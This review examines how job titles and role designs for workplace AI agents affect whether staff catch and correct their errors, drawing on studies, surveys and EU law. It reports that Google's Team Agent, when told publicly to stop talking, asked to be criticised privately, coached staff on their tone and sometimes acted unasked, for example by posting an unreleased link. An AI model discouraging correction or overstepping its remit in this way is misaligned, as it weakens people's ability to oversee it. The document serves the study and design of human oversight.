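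An agent can also get worse, for instance after a change of model or when it starts to receive a new type of invoice. If the error rate returned to 10% while the reviewer still caught only 20% of errors, 80 errors would get through, twice as many as at the beginning. The reviewer would probably notice the change, because catches would jump from two a month to 20. A rise from 1% to 2% would be much harder to spot, since the reviewer would catch about four errors instead of two, which could be luck. A reviewer who finds so few errors has little direct evidence of how good the agent is, and may judge it by other signs, including its job title.

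## Interviews, deployments and surveys in real workplaces

Few experiments last long enough for people to decide for themselves what an agent is. In a workplace, staff may use the same agent for months, in front of colleagues, and ignore the title the company gave it. Most of the evidence from workplaces comes from interviews and questionnaires, which can show how attempts to challenge an agent go wrong, but not how often.

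### Google's Team Agent

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, an AI agent that more than 20 teams at Google used over five months. It had its own account and took part in team chats, shared documents and code repositories. It answered questions, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and summarised discussions, often without anyone asking. It sent more than 11,000 responses. Its developers gave it a friendly, sociable manner so that staff would treat it as a teammate rather than merely a tool.

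The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026. Eleven were software engineers. Four had used the agent for five months, and four for only a week. The researchers deliberately chose people with good and bad opinions of it, so the number on each side is weak evidence of how common each opinion was.

All 17 participants were volunteers at one technology company, where people are used to trying out new AI. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent. They did not run the interviews and saw only the final findings and anonymised quotations, and the interviewers told participants this. Even so, participants were discussing their employer's product with researchers from the same company.

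### An agent that objected to public criticism

In one team, an engineering lead told Team Agent in a team-wide channel to "stop talking". The agent privately thanked the lead for the feedback but asked the lead, "as a team member", to take such comments offline. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot with the group. A colleague who described the episode to the researchers concluded that the agent "has a feeling".

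In theory, an AI should be easy to contradict because criticism can't hurt it. A message like this weakens that advantage, since people may feel rude criticising software that appears to mind. It particularly discourages public criticism. If a lead corrects an agent only in private, teammates who use the same agent don't learn of the mistake and may run into it themselves.

This lead made the exchange public, and nothing in the episode shows that anyone became more reluctant to criticise the agent. But the lead was senior, and a new employee who received the same message might have taken it as a reprimand.

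Team Agent also coached people on how they communicated. It privately messaged one employee about the tone of a sarcastic joke, and a teammate was "freaked" out. Another participant reported a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid a complaint from the agent. Staff who become that careful about their tone may also soften their criticism of the agent's work.

### Silence and side conversations

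One participant described a "bystander effect" in group chats. When somebody asked for help, the agent replied but didn't help, and colleagues who saw the reply said nothing because "they assume someone is handling it". People on another participant's team used emoji to signal that they had seen a message or dealt with it, so an emoji from the agent could also make a neglected request look settled.

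Colleagues seem to have stayed silent because they thought the problem was no longer theirs, as a manager might think of a budget drafted by an "AI employee", and not because they feared a superior. A job title could make this worse, because a reply from an "IT support specialist" looks more like somebody taking charge than a reply from a search tool does. But this is one person's account, and Qadri and colleagues did not count how many requests went unanswered before and after the agent arrived.

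One participant moved sensitive discussions about hiring to a chat that the agent could not read, and others kept private chats to preserve some autonomy. One suspected that the team was using its main chat less, though the researchers did not measure this. People may be franker about the agent's mistakes in a side chat, but the agent's administrator and the colleagues outside that chat won't hear about them.

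### Demoted to intern

The company had not clearly settled where Team Agent stood in the hierarchy, so staff worked it out for themselves. Participants called it a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" and a new hire. Qadri and colleagues interpret these labels as a way for people to assert that they have power over the agent.

The nicknames may also describe the quality of its work. In the experiment with ALEX-3, managers read the label before they saw any documents, whereas Google's staff saw the work first and chose a label to suit it. If people often label agents this way, a company's official title for an agent may matter most in the first few weeks, before people have formed their own opinion.

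A low rank did not always lead to useful correction. One participant felt obliged to "watch its every action", but another learned early on not to trust the agent and began ignoring it. Someone who ignores an agent avoids its errors but doesn't correct them for everyone else. A participant from a third team compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. When that many people can correct an agent, each can leave the job to the others.

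People also seem to have had less patience with the agent than with a human junior. One participant said that colleagues would take the time to explain something to a junior member of staff but expected an agent to "bring value". This supports the view that people find it easier to criticise an AI than a person, although impatient criticism may not be accurate.

### Mistakes that staff noticed

Interviewees described several errors that Team Agent had made. In one team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, although executives don't fix bugs. In another, it left a string of comments on shared documents, flagging contradictions that were only differences between successive versions. Developers lost part of the next morning to the pile of notifications. The agent also cited out-of-date notes with great confidence, and it posted a link to a poster that its author didn't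 want anyone to see yet.

The case closest to a report having no effect came from the team with the vice-president, which had given the agent a name and female pronouns. One participant said they had told the agent to respond less often. It agreed, but the participant had "no idea where that updated in her memory". The correction may have worked, but someone who can't tell whether it did has less reason to make another.

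Repairs were difficult too. Qadri and colleagues point out that ordinary office software has no easy way to isolate and undo an agent's changes to a shared document. A person who spots one wrong edit may therefore fix only that edit, without checking what else went wrong.

These cases don't show the effect of calling the agent a "teammate", because Team Agent had a sociable manner by default and no comparison group used the same agent presented as a plain tool. People with very different attitudes to the agent noticed errors. The team that named it knew about its mistakes with the vice-president, and the participant who described the false comments had rejected the teammate idea altogether ("My teammates are humans").

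These errors were also hard to miss, because they set off notifications or embarrassed somebody. An employee who trusted the agent and unknowingly let a wrong figure into a report could not have told the interviewers about it.

Company-wide counts of failures have a similar gap, because they can include only the failures that somebody recognised and was willing to disclose. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, cites research in which 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and only 38% had a programme to govern their use of AI.

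### Staff who want an agent to contradict them

Some of Google's staff wanted Team Agent to challenge them more. One said that a good project manager tells you when you are talking nonsense, and did not want the agent to be "really deferential". A participant who managed people thought it would be good for the agent to speak up if they behaved badly in the team chat and nobody else was willing to say so. Others disliked the idea, and one said that such feedback is a manager's job and should never come from an agent. Even the participant who wanted a less deferential agent acknowledged that people dislike being "babysat" by one.

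In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture at Microsoft. They interviewed 22 employees and listed 75 qualities that people value in co-workers. They then surveyed 1,534 others, of whom 732 rated how important these qualities were in a human co-worker and 802 in an AI.

Interviewees complained about AI that agrees too readily. One said that when they spoke to it firmly, "it's gonna listen to everything I say". Another wanted the AI to object before following an instruction to delete a code repository, but to follow orders when it had no good reason to refuse. In general, people wanted an AI that would question their decisions without making decisions for them. One survey respondent described an AI that had acted before anyone intended it to, and said, "I had to then do damage control".

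People at Microsoft also described different rules for when to stop checking a human colleague's work and when to stop checking an AI's. One interviewee said that once you realise a human colleague is extremely good, you trust them, but held AI to a "much higher standard of accuracy" and did not trust it blindly. If a job title leads people to judge an AI as they would judge a colleague, they might stop checking sooner after a run of good work. The study did not test this, because its questions covered AI tools people had used, whatever the tools' titles.

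Survey respondents said they wanted to be able to check an AI's work. When they explained why they valued qualities like honesty and transparency in an AI, 71.7% of their reasons were defensive, such as being able to assess its output and catch errors. But only 10.7% of the employees who received the survey responded, and people who want to be able to check an AI's work may not actually do so.

### Who owns a teammate's mistake

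For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about how they decide whether to build a language model into their work. The distinction between "tool" and "teammate" emerged from the researchers' analysis of the answers; the interviewers did not bring up either word. The researchers refined the distinction in follow-up interviews with 15 of the participants.

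When people thought of the model as a tool, a human made the decision and was responsible for it, and they could specify when someone had to review the output. They attributed errors to the tool's limits or to misuse. When they thought of it as a teammate, they found review harder to formalise, and it was no longer clear who was responsible for an error. One researcher said, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". People did welcome a teammate for work such as brainstorming, because nobody had to act on its ideas and a person still made the final decision.

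This confusion about responsibility made the designers and developers more cautious. They delayed systems, restricted them or added reviews, and sometimes abandoned systems they thought would perform well. By contrast, at firms with AI agents on an organisation chart, the managers Wiles and colleagues tested shifted accountability towards the "AI employee" and caught fewer errors. This may be because the designers were still deciding whether to use a model at all, whereas the managers already had ALEX-3's drafts and 20 minutes to review them.

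"Teammate" also means different things in the two studies. The designers meant a model that contributed to the reasoning and had some real influence over the decision. Giving a model that role changes what it does, which would justify more caution whatever people called it. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a job title alone. Vishwarupe and colleagues also recorded how people explained their decisions, but did not watch anyone review a model's work.

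Microsoft's staff considered it more important for a human co-worker than for an AI to be accountable for mistakes. They disagreed about whether it matters if an AI takes "genuine ownership" of its work, and a substantial minority rated this unimportant or even harmful. One interviewee's worst case was an AI that made decisions the interviewee should have made and left a mess the interviewee would have to answer for. People who expect to be blamed for an AI's mistakes have a good reason to check its work.

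### Asking a colleague to take a look

A reviewer who doubts an AI's work can ask a colleague for a second opinion. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested whether using AI makes people less inclined to ask. In their study, 248 US office workers each read up to ten short scenarios, yielding 2,444 usable ratings. In each scenario, the participant had done some work for a presentation due that day, with or without AI. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

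These ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when the participant had used AI. The fall was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points). It was 0.26 points for "proofing", which meant getting feedback on the work itself and was the task most like having somebody check it. The falls for finding information and seeking reassurance were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Chow and colleagues also varied the AI's "role", meaning whether it assisted the participant or completed the whole task. This made no significant difference to help-seeking (0.04 points, p = 0.20), and the 95% confidence interval was fairly narrow, from about −0.02 to +0.09. The study did not test the effect of job titles, because the AI was a company tool called Assist in every scenario.

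Whether colleagues could see the exchange with the AI mattered much more. Participants' help-seeking ratings were 0.31 points lower when they had used the AI privately than in a shared workspace. By rough arithmetic, help-seeking was about 0.39 points below the no-AI level after private use, but only about 0.09 below it after shared use. Participants said that in a shared workspace they would not have to describe the problem from scratch, and colleagues could see they had already tried to solve it. One said that asking for help after using AI privately "felt more vulnerable".

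Managers in the experiment with ALEX-3 asked for a second reviewer more often when the AI was called an "employee" and their firm had AI agents on its org chart. Chow and colleagues found lower ratings, but they compared using AI with not using it and never changed the label, so the two results don't contradict each other. The participants also differed, because Chow and colleagues excluded anyone who had more than one direct report or who distrusted AI. In their sample, the few who described their job as managerial were about half a point more willing to seek help than junior staff.

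These were intentions towards invented colleagues. Real colleagues also have to respond, and Google's experience suggests that making an AI's replies visible can discourage them from doing so. Everyone in the chat could see Team Agent's replies, and seeing one led colleagues to assume somebody was handling the problem. Sharing an AI's work could therefore make people more willing to ask a question but make their colleagues slower to answer it.

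### How common AI employees are

The widest survey covered the 1,261 HR and finance managers who registered for the experiment with ALEX-3. Of these, 23% said their company lists AI agents on a chart, and 31% said their company's leaders present AI as a teammate or employee.

These figures describe the managers who answered, not companies in general, and more than half of those managers worked at companies with over 1,000 employees. The question covered "org and/or work charts", so a company could be counted even if it only showed an agent in a workflow diagram and gave it no boss or rank.

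| What managers reported | No AI agents on a chart | AI agents on a chart |
|---|---|---|
| The company presents AI as a tool | 56% | 76% |
| The company presents AI as a teammate | 24% | 51% |
| The company presents AI as a way to speed up careers | 27% | 51% |
| The company dissuades people from using AI | 9% | 18% |
| Their own manager encourages them to use AI | 53% | 71% |
| "I review AI-generated content more thoroughly" | 59% | 66% |

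Talk of AI teammates is more common than formal recognition of agents on an org chart. The percentages imply that about three in five managers whose leaders talk this way work at companies with no agents on the chart. In the experiment, the "employee" label had no detectable effect on error-catching at such companies. If that result holds up, much of this talk may have little effect on how people check for errors.

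Among managers at companies with AI agents on the org chart, three-quarters said their company presents AI as a tool and half said it presents AI as a teammate, which suggests that many of these companies present it as both. A senior executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues about an agent, given the pseudonym Orion, that had a job description and performance targets and was "technically an equivalent peer". Orion ranked higher than ALEX-3, but there are no figures on how many agents are ranked as peers.

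Among managers who read about an AI tool in the experiment and whose firms had no agents on an org chart, only 33% said they would be comfortable with one there. BCG also reports that managers were 13% more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when leaders described AI as people. This is a correlation between workplaces, and it is unclear how that uncertainty would affect checking. A manager who feels threatened by an agent may look harder for its mistakes, or may avoid pointing them out for fear of seeming defensive.

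### Managers who say they check more

At companies with AI agents on the org chart, 66% of managers said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere. The difference is barely statistically significant (p is about 0.03 by a rough calculation), but it is the opposite of what the experiment found, where managers at those companies caught fewer errors when the AI was presented as an "employee".

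Both findings can be true, because the survey compared managers at two kinds of company, while the experiment compared two labels within each kind. A manager could be careful with AI output in general but less careful when it comes from an AI employee. The survey would not have detected this difference, because its question was about AI-generated content, not AI employees.

That cannot be the whole explanation. More thorough reviewing should produce better results, but even with the "tool" label, managers at companies with agents on an org chart did no better than the rest. Their average accuracy score (F1) was 0.44, compared with 0.49 elsewhere, though this gap may be due to chance or to more of them being junior managers.

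The wording of the question may be partly to blame, because "more thoroughly" leaves the baseline open. A manager who spends three minutes on an AI's draft and two on a trusted colleague's could truthfully agree, and so could one who spends 30 minutes and 20. Managers at companies with agents on a chart also agreed more often with most of the statements about how their company presents AI, including that the company dissuades people from using AI, which seems to conflict with the other statements. Their companies may send mixed messages, or these managers may have been readier to tick a box, which would also raise the 66%.

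Even managers who do spend longer on AI drafts may not find more errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers tested their agent's code and still missed defects. People are also poor judges of how they behave towards authority, as Hofling's study of nurses showed.

This kind of self-report could be even less reliable if managers shift responsibility to the AI. Kropp, one of the experiment's authors, warned in Fortune (2026) against letting people "transfer the responsibility mentally" to it. A manager who thinks checking the figures is ALEX-3's job may feel that reading the memo once and approving it is a thorough review.

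## Role designs meant to keep people checking

People who say they review an AI's work thoroughly may not do so, which is a reason to build checking into their jobs. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly with AI systems that had no job title. Having people form their own view before they see the AI's answer has some of the best evidence, although it takes time and sometimes fails. Telling people they are responsible has worked in some experiments but not others. Much of the advice about AI employees, such as giving each one a human owner, is sensible but untested.

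### Making people answer for their decisions

Early tests used simulated cockpits. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, had 80 students track a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that gave instructions on when to respond. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map could not. Over 100 events, the aid gave no instruction for six and wrong instructions for six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events with no instruction, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid).

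In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions could reduce errors from automation bias, according to *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023). *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students with a 60%-reliable aid made more identification errors than those with an 80%-reliable one, but the difference disappeared when they were held accountable.

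Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on how well they flew simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an experimenter may be able to add little accountability for people who already answer for mistakes in their jobs.

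The experiment in *Check the box!* is closer to office work. In it, 93 people, nearly all students, played HR professionals who used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Some participants read that the law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it. Others read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A control group read neither message.

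In the first task, people given the warning about errors opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. People given the message about responsibility opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than the control group, although they agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible.

The warning significantly raised only some of the measures of checking, and the warned group chose no more of the right applicants than the control group did. But the warned group rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5). Most people chose at least four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit from either message.

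These results suggest that general reminders of responsibility have little effect. Holding an approver accountable for something specific, such as whether they opened the purchase order, probably works better. It also matters who holds them accountable, because people may lean towards what their audience prefers, as Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*.

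### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing functions" are designs that make people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by hiding it until they have committed to an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did, although only in one-off decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

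Not every experiment finds this benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites one in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. People also abandon answers they have already committed to. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered every question alone first, but still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

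Even if recording reviewers' first answers doesn't change anyone's mind, it lets the firm see how often they switched from right to wrong, which a record of approvals alone can't show.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a lighter version on 214 people who were using AI for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, some answered both kinds, and the rest answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they did not increase mental effort. Combining the two kinds may have been useless or even harmful. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a firm that asked its staff to choose between the designs would probably have ended up with the less effective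 one.

An invoice agent could ask the approver a question about assumptions, such as "What shows that the goods arrived?" Answering takes less time than working out the payment from scratch, but nobody knows whether the question would still make the approver check on the two-hundredth invoice, when they can type the answer without thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) warns that forcing functions have sometimes made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. It also notes that designers usually build friction into the interface and rarely into the AI's role. An agent's role could instead be to gather the documents, raise questions, and show its recommendation only after the approver has entered a figure.

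In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made even obvious errors harder to detect.

Explanations are easier for staff to tolerate, but they don't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which they did so only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A paragraph on why an invoice looks correct does little to help an approver verify it, but a memo that shows the invoice total beside the purchase order total, and links to both documents, makes checking easier.

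### An AI that argues the other side

Firms could also give an AI the job of objecting. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2024), groups made decisions with help from an AI model while a separate language model played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate argued against the AI model's recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI model appropriately. The devil's advocates generally did not make the work feel much harder.

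Assigning a devil's advocate mainly makes objecting less socially risky, because nobody else has to object first. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, a lone dissenter made people reject good advice as well as bad, and a devil's advocate could do the same. If an agent is right about 95 invoices in 100 and the advocate objects to all 100, then 95 of the objections are to correct recommendations, and staff would soon learn to ignore the advocate.

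A devil's advocate would be more useful if it had to point to a specific document or figure, and was allowed to report that it had found nothing wrong. It also needs to be somewhat independent of the agent it criticises, since two agents on the same model may miss the same errors.

### Planting errors

A firm that plants known errors in an agent's work can measure how many its reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 40% of false negatives, in which the AI had overlooked something, and 51% of false positives.

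Errors that the experts failed to catch seem to have had a limited effect. The experts changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong assessment and 17% after seeing a correct one. They could fall back on their own ratings, but a manager who only approves an agent's memo has none, so any error the manager misses stays in the approved memo.

Planted errors could also train people, if reviewers learn promptly which ones they missed. *Check the box!* cites several process-control experiments in which people who practised with a system that made mistakes later relied on it less. Those experiments exposed people to real failures during training, which is different from planting errors in daily work for years.

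Planted errors are especially useful when an agent is very accurate, because reviewers tend to miss rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. If an agent writes 1,000 memos a month and ten contain errors, planting 20 more errors would raise the share of memos with errors from 1% to about 3%.

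The same 20 errors give only a rough measure of one reviewer. If the reviewer catches eight, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. After six months at that rate, the reviewer would have caught 48 of 120 errors, and the interval would narrow to between 32% and 49%. A firm should therefore be slow to reward or punish anyone for a single month's score.

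Planting errors takes an auditor's time, and the firm needs a reliable way to stop a fake invoice from being paid. Staff may also resent the planted errors as a trap. Telling them beforehand that some memos will contain planted errors would probably reduce the resentment, and it doesn't have to spoil the measurement as long as they don't know which ones.

### Agents that correct their own mistakes

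An agent that admits an error seems more honest than one that leaves others to find it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, a chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

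All three corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. But people rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the web page (4.76) corrected it, and they also rated it as more expert. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs an error without damaging credibility. The study had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so it can't show whether making and correcting a mistake raised trust, lowered it or left it unchanged.

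The study did not measure checking either. One participant said that Drew's correction had "reinforced my trust in him providing accurate information". A reviewer who feels like that might assume that the agent will catch its other errors too. Sen and Lee cite an earlier study in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none. That belief is risky if the agent catches only some of its errors.

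Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a memo and the reviewer catches half, so 50 get through. Now suppose the agent visibly corrects 60 of the errors before the reviewer sees the memo, and this reassures the reviewer so much that they catch only 10% of the remaining 40. Then 36 get through, and the firm is better off. If the agent had corrected only 40 errors, 54 would have gotten through, and the firm would have been worse off. The result depends on how many errors the agent leaves behind, which the reviewer can't tell from a polite correction.

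Warnings raise a similar problem. *From doubt to trust* (Qi, Yan and Ren, 2026) surveyed 385 employees in China who regularly worked with AI. Those whose AI gave more safety warnings and guidance tended to see it as more capable and benevolent, and were more willing to work with it. The survey shows a correlation, and willingness to work with an AI is not the same as willingness to check it.

Having the agent state what it could not verify would be more useful than a general warning such as "I may make mistakes," which applies equally to every memo. An approver who reads "I could not find a delivery note" knows where to look. A firm could test either message by planting errors that the agent does not mention and counting how many of them people find.

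### Proposals for the agent's role

Other proposals directly address how firms define an agent's place at work. No experiment appears to have tested any of them as part of an AI employee's role. The table shows whether each one mainly affects how responsible people feel, how likely they think an error is, or how awkward it is to object.

| Proposed design | Main route | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
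| A named human owner for each agent | Responsibility | One person answers for the agent's faults and gets them fixed |
| Minimum review standards | Responsibility and social cost | Approvers answer for specific checks, and checking implies no distrust |
| Escalation that adds to the reviewer's own check | Responsibility | Asking for help does not hand over the checking |
| Autonomy in steps | Estimated error | Trust depends on the agent's record at a particular task |
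| Visible marks on the agent's actions, with easy reversal | Responsibility | Staff can see that no human has dealt with a problem, and can undo mistakes |
| A reporting channel outside the sponsor's control | Social cost | People can report errors without confronting the agent's backer |
| A tool-like title | Responsibility | The person using the agent still feels that the work is theirs |
| A junior title | Estimated error | Staff expect mistakes and look for them |

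Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing every agent with an accountable human owner. Their results suggest that a job title alone won't get people to correct an agent's faults. About 85% of managers in the tool group were willing to give feedback to improve whatever had drafted their documents. Calling the drafter a human employee raised that share by about eight percentage points. Calling it an AI employee raised the share by about two points, an increase that could easily be chance.

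Giving the agent an owner could reduce checking if approvers start to think that any error is the owner's problem. The role description should therefore make the owner responsible for the agent's instructions, permissions and error rate, and the approver responsible for doing the required checks on each payment.

Wiles and colleagues also recommend minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions. Like the two-challenge rule in aviation, these standards let people question work without singling anyone out, because they are following an agreed procedure. A standard should specify an action that leaves evidence, such as entering the purchase order total, because people told only to "review carefully" can believe they have done so even when they haven't.

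They argue that escalation should supplement a manager's own check, not replace it. Suppose a manager who reads a document catches 37% of its errors, and a second reviewer catches 40% of what remains. Together they catch 62%. If the manager passes the document on unread, the second reviewer catches only 40%.

A second person is not a dependable safeguard. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Teaching participants about automation bias and encouraging them to verify the system improved their performance. A second reviewer would probably add more by starting from the source documents than by reading the agent's memo and the first reviewer's approval.

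Google staff who used Team Agent wanted it to earn its independence. One compared this to giving a new junior employee easy tasks first, and another said of the agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Qadri and colleagues therefore recommend that teams start with tight limits and relax them as an agent shows competence. They also suggest each team agree to take on the agent, since people who felt that managers had imposed it were less patient with its failures.

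An organization that grants an AI autonomy in steps has to decide how much evidence is enough. If auditors check n cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 150 clean cases to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 2%, and about 300 for 1%. This assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only half, these limits double to 4% and 2%.

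The record should also count only for the task on which the agent earned it. A Google employee pointed out that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that is unusual in people. Matching 300 invoices correctly is little evidence that an agent can spot a fraudulent change of bank details. The firm should restart the count when it changes the underlying model.

Qadri and colleagues propose putting distinctive marks on anything the agent does in a chat and providing a simple way to undo its work. A mark such as "automatic reply, no person assigned" might have prevented the silence in the team whose members thought the agent was handling a request. An undo option makes mistakes easier to correct, but it could lead people to check less beforehand. That is reasonable for a calendar entry but not for a payment that the firm can't recover.

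A separate reporting channel matters most when the agent has a powerful sponsor. Reports could go to internal audit, with the sponsor seeing totals but no names. People also need to hear what happened to their reports, since many stay silent when they expect nothing to change. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures, but trust rose above its original level when people were shown that the robot had improved. A reply such as "we changed the rule on 4 May and rechecked 60 invoices" is likely to encourage more reporting than an automatic message of thanks.

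### "Tool", "teammate" or neither

The argument for calling AI a "tool" is that this keeps responsibility with the person using it. That fits what Wiles and colleagues found at firms with AI agents on the organisation chart and what Vishwarupe and colleagues heard in their interviews. Calling AI a tool may also be kinder to staff. One manager quoted by Krass thought putting AI on the chart would make people feel easy to replace.

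Qadri and colleagues think "tool" misdescribes an agent that takes initiative. A person using an ordinary tool starts the action, sets its limits and answers for the result. Team Agent often acted without being asked, so it was not always clear who the "user" was. Calling it a tool could lead a firm to think its existing rules are enough. Qadri and colleagues also object to calling an agent a "teammate" without qualification, because the word suggests that the agent has something at stake and can be accountable as a colleague can. They prefer to treat agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", with its own permissions and rules.

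These positions partly answer different questions. Qadri and colleagues ask which category describes the agent accurately, while the ALEX-3 experiment tested how a label affects reviewers. "Tool" could be an incomplete description and still make people check more carefully. But the AI in that experiment drafted documents for a manager to review, and the label's advantage might disappear with an agent that acts when nobody is watching.

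The conflict is sharper over the organisation chart. Qadri and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit position in the hierarchy so that it is clear who is accountable, but Wiles and colleagues found weaker checking at firms that already list agents on a chart. A firm could try to make accountability clear without weakening checking by listing the agent under its owner's name, as a system that person runs, rather than in its own box. Nobody has tested whether this would work.

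Evidence that a junior title keeps people checking is mixed. Karli and colleagues' "subordinate" robot was easier to contradict, but it also said it was still learning. ALEX-3 was a subordinate too, and some managers missed its errors. The warning about mistakes may matter more than the rank. A plain description of the task, such as "invoice-matching agent", has the advantage of staying accurate as the agent develops.

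### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

The article does not regulate job titles or guarantee that anyone will use the power to override. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article's requirements into practical questions for firms that use AI in hiring. Can a recruiter correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking, or only intervene in exceptional cases defined beforehand? Does the interface show one prediction or several alternatives? When a recruiter disagrees with the AI, does the disagreement lead to an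 update of the system?

Warning people about a system's errors and giving them the power to override it address different failures. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a system without looking at readily available contrary evidence from those who know of such evidence and follow the system anyway. A warning may help the first group look, but the second group needs the authority and confidence to act on what they already know. An override button gives recruiters only part of what they need if their firm questions them each time they press it.

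Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including many that firms use in employment, education and credit assessment. It would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants or evaluates employees' performance. An agent that only matches invoices to purchase orders would generally fall outside it, though the agent's owner could still follow the rules voluntarily.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to uses such as employment and credit from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2027 or 2028 for the high-risk rules as a whole. The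 later date, 2 August 2028, is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Rewriting an invoice agent's role

The table below shows how the role of Heath Ledger, the invented invoice agent, could be rewritten without changing the software or the work. The sums of money and time limits are illustrative.

| Part of the role | Original description | New description | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
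| Title | Heath Ledger, accounts payable specialist | Invoice-matching agent. It prepares recommendations and cannot release payments | Describes the task without implying experience or a person to blame |
| Owner | Heath Ledger is responsible for invoice intake and routing | The accounts payable manager, by name, answers for the agent's instructions and error rate. Whoever signs a payment answers for the checks on it | Keeps responsibility with people and separates the two duties |
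| Review rule | A manager approves each payment | For invoices over $5,000, new suppliers and changed bank details, the approver enters the amount due from the purchase order before seeing the recommendation. The same applies to a random one in 20 of the rest | Secures an independent judgment where errors cost most, and samples the routine work |
| Error report | Tell Heath Ledger in the shared inbox | Report the error to internal audit. The owner replies within five working days, saying what has changed | Avoids the agent's sponsor and shows that reporting has an effect |

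The review rule takes the most time. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, 80 of which fall into the high-risk groups. The rule covers those 80 and one in 20 of the other 920, or 126 invoices in total. If entering the amount takes four extra minutes per invoice, the rule adds about eight and a half hours of work a month. Applying it to every invoice would add about 67 hours and might well exhaust the approvers' patience.

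When a supplier's bank account has changed, the approver should also telephone the supplier on a number the firm already had, because the purchase order can't show whether the request is genuine. An approver who wants a second opinion should record their own figure and the reason for their doubt. The second reviewer should work from the source documents before seeing either recommendation.

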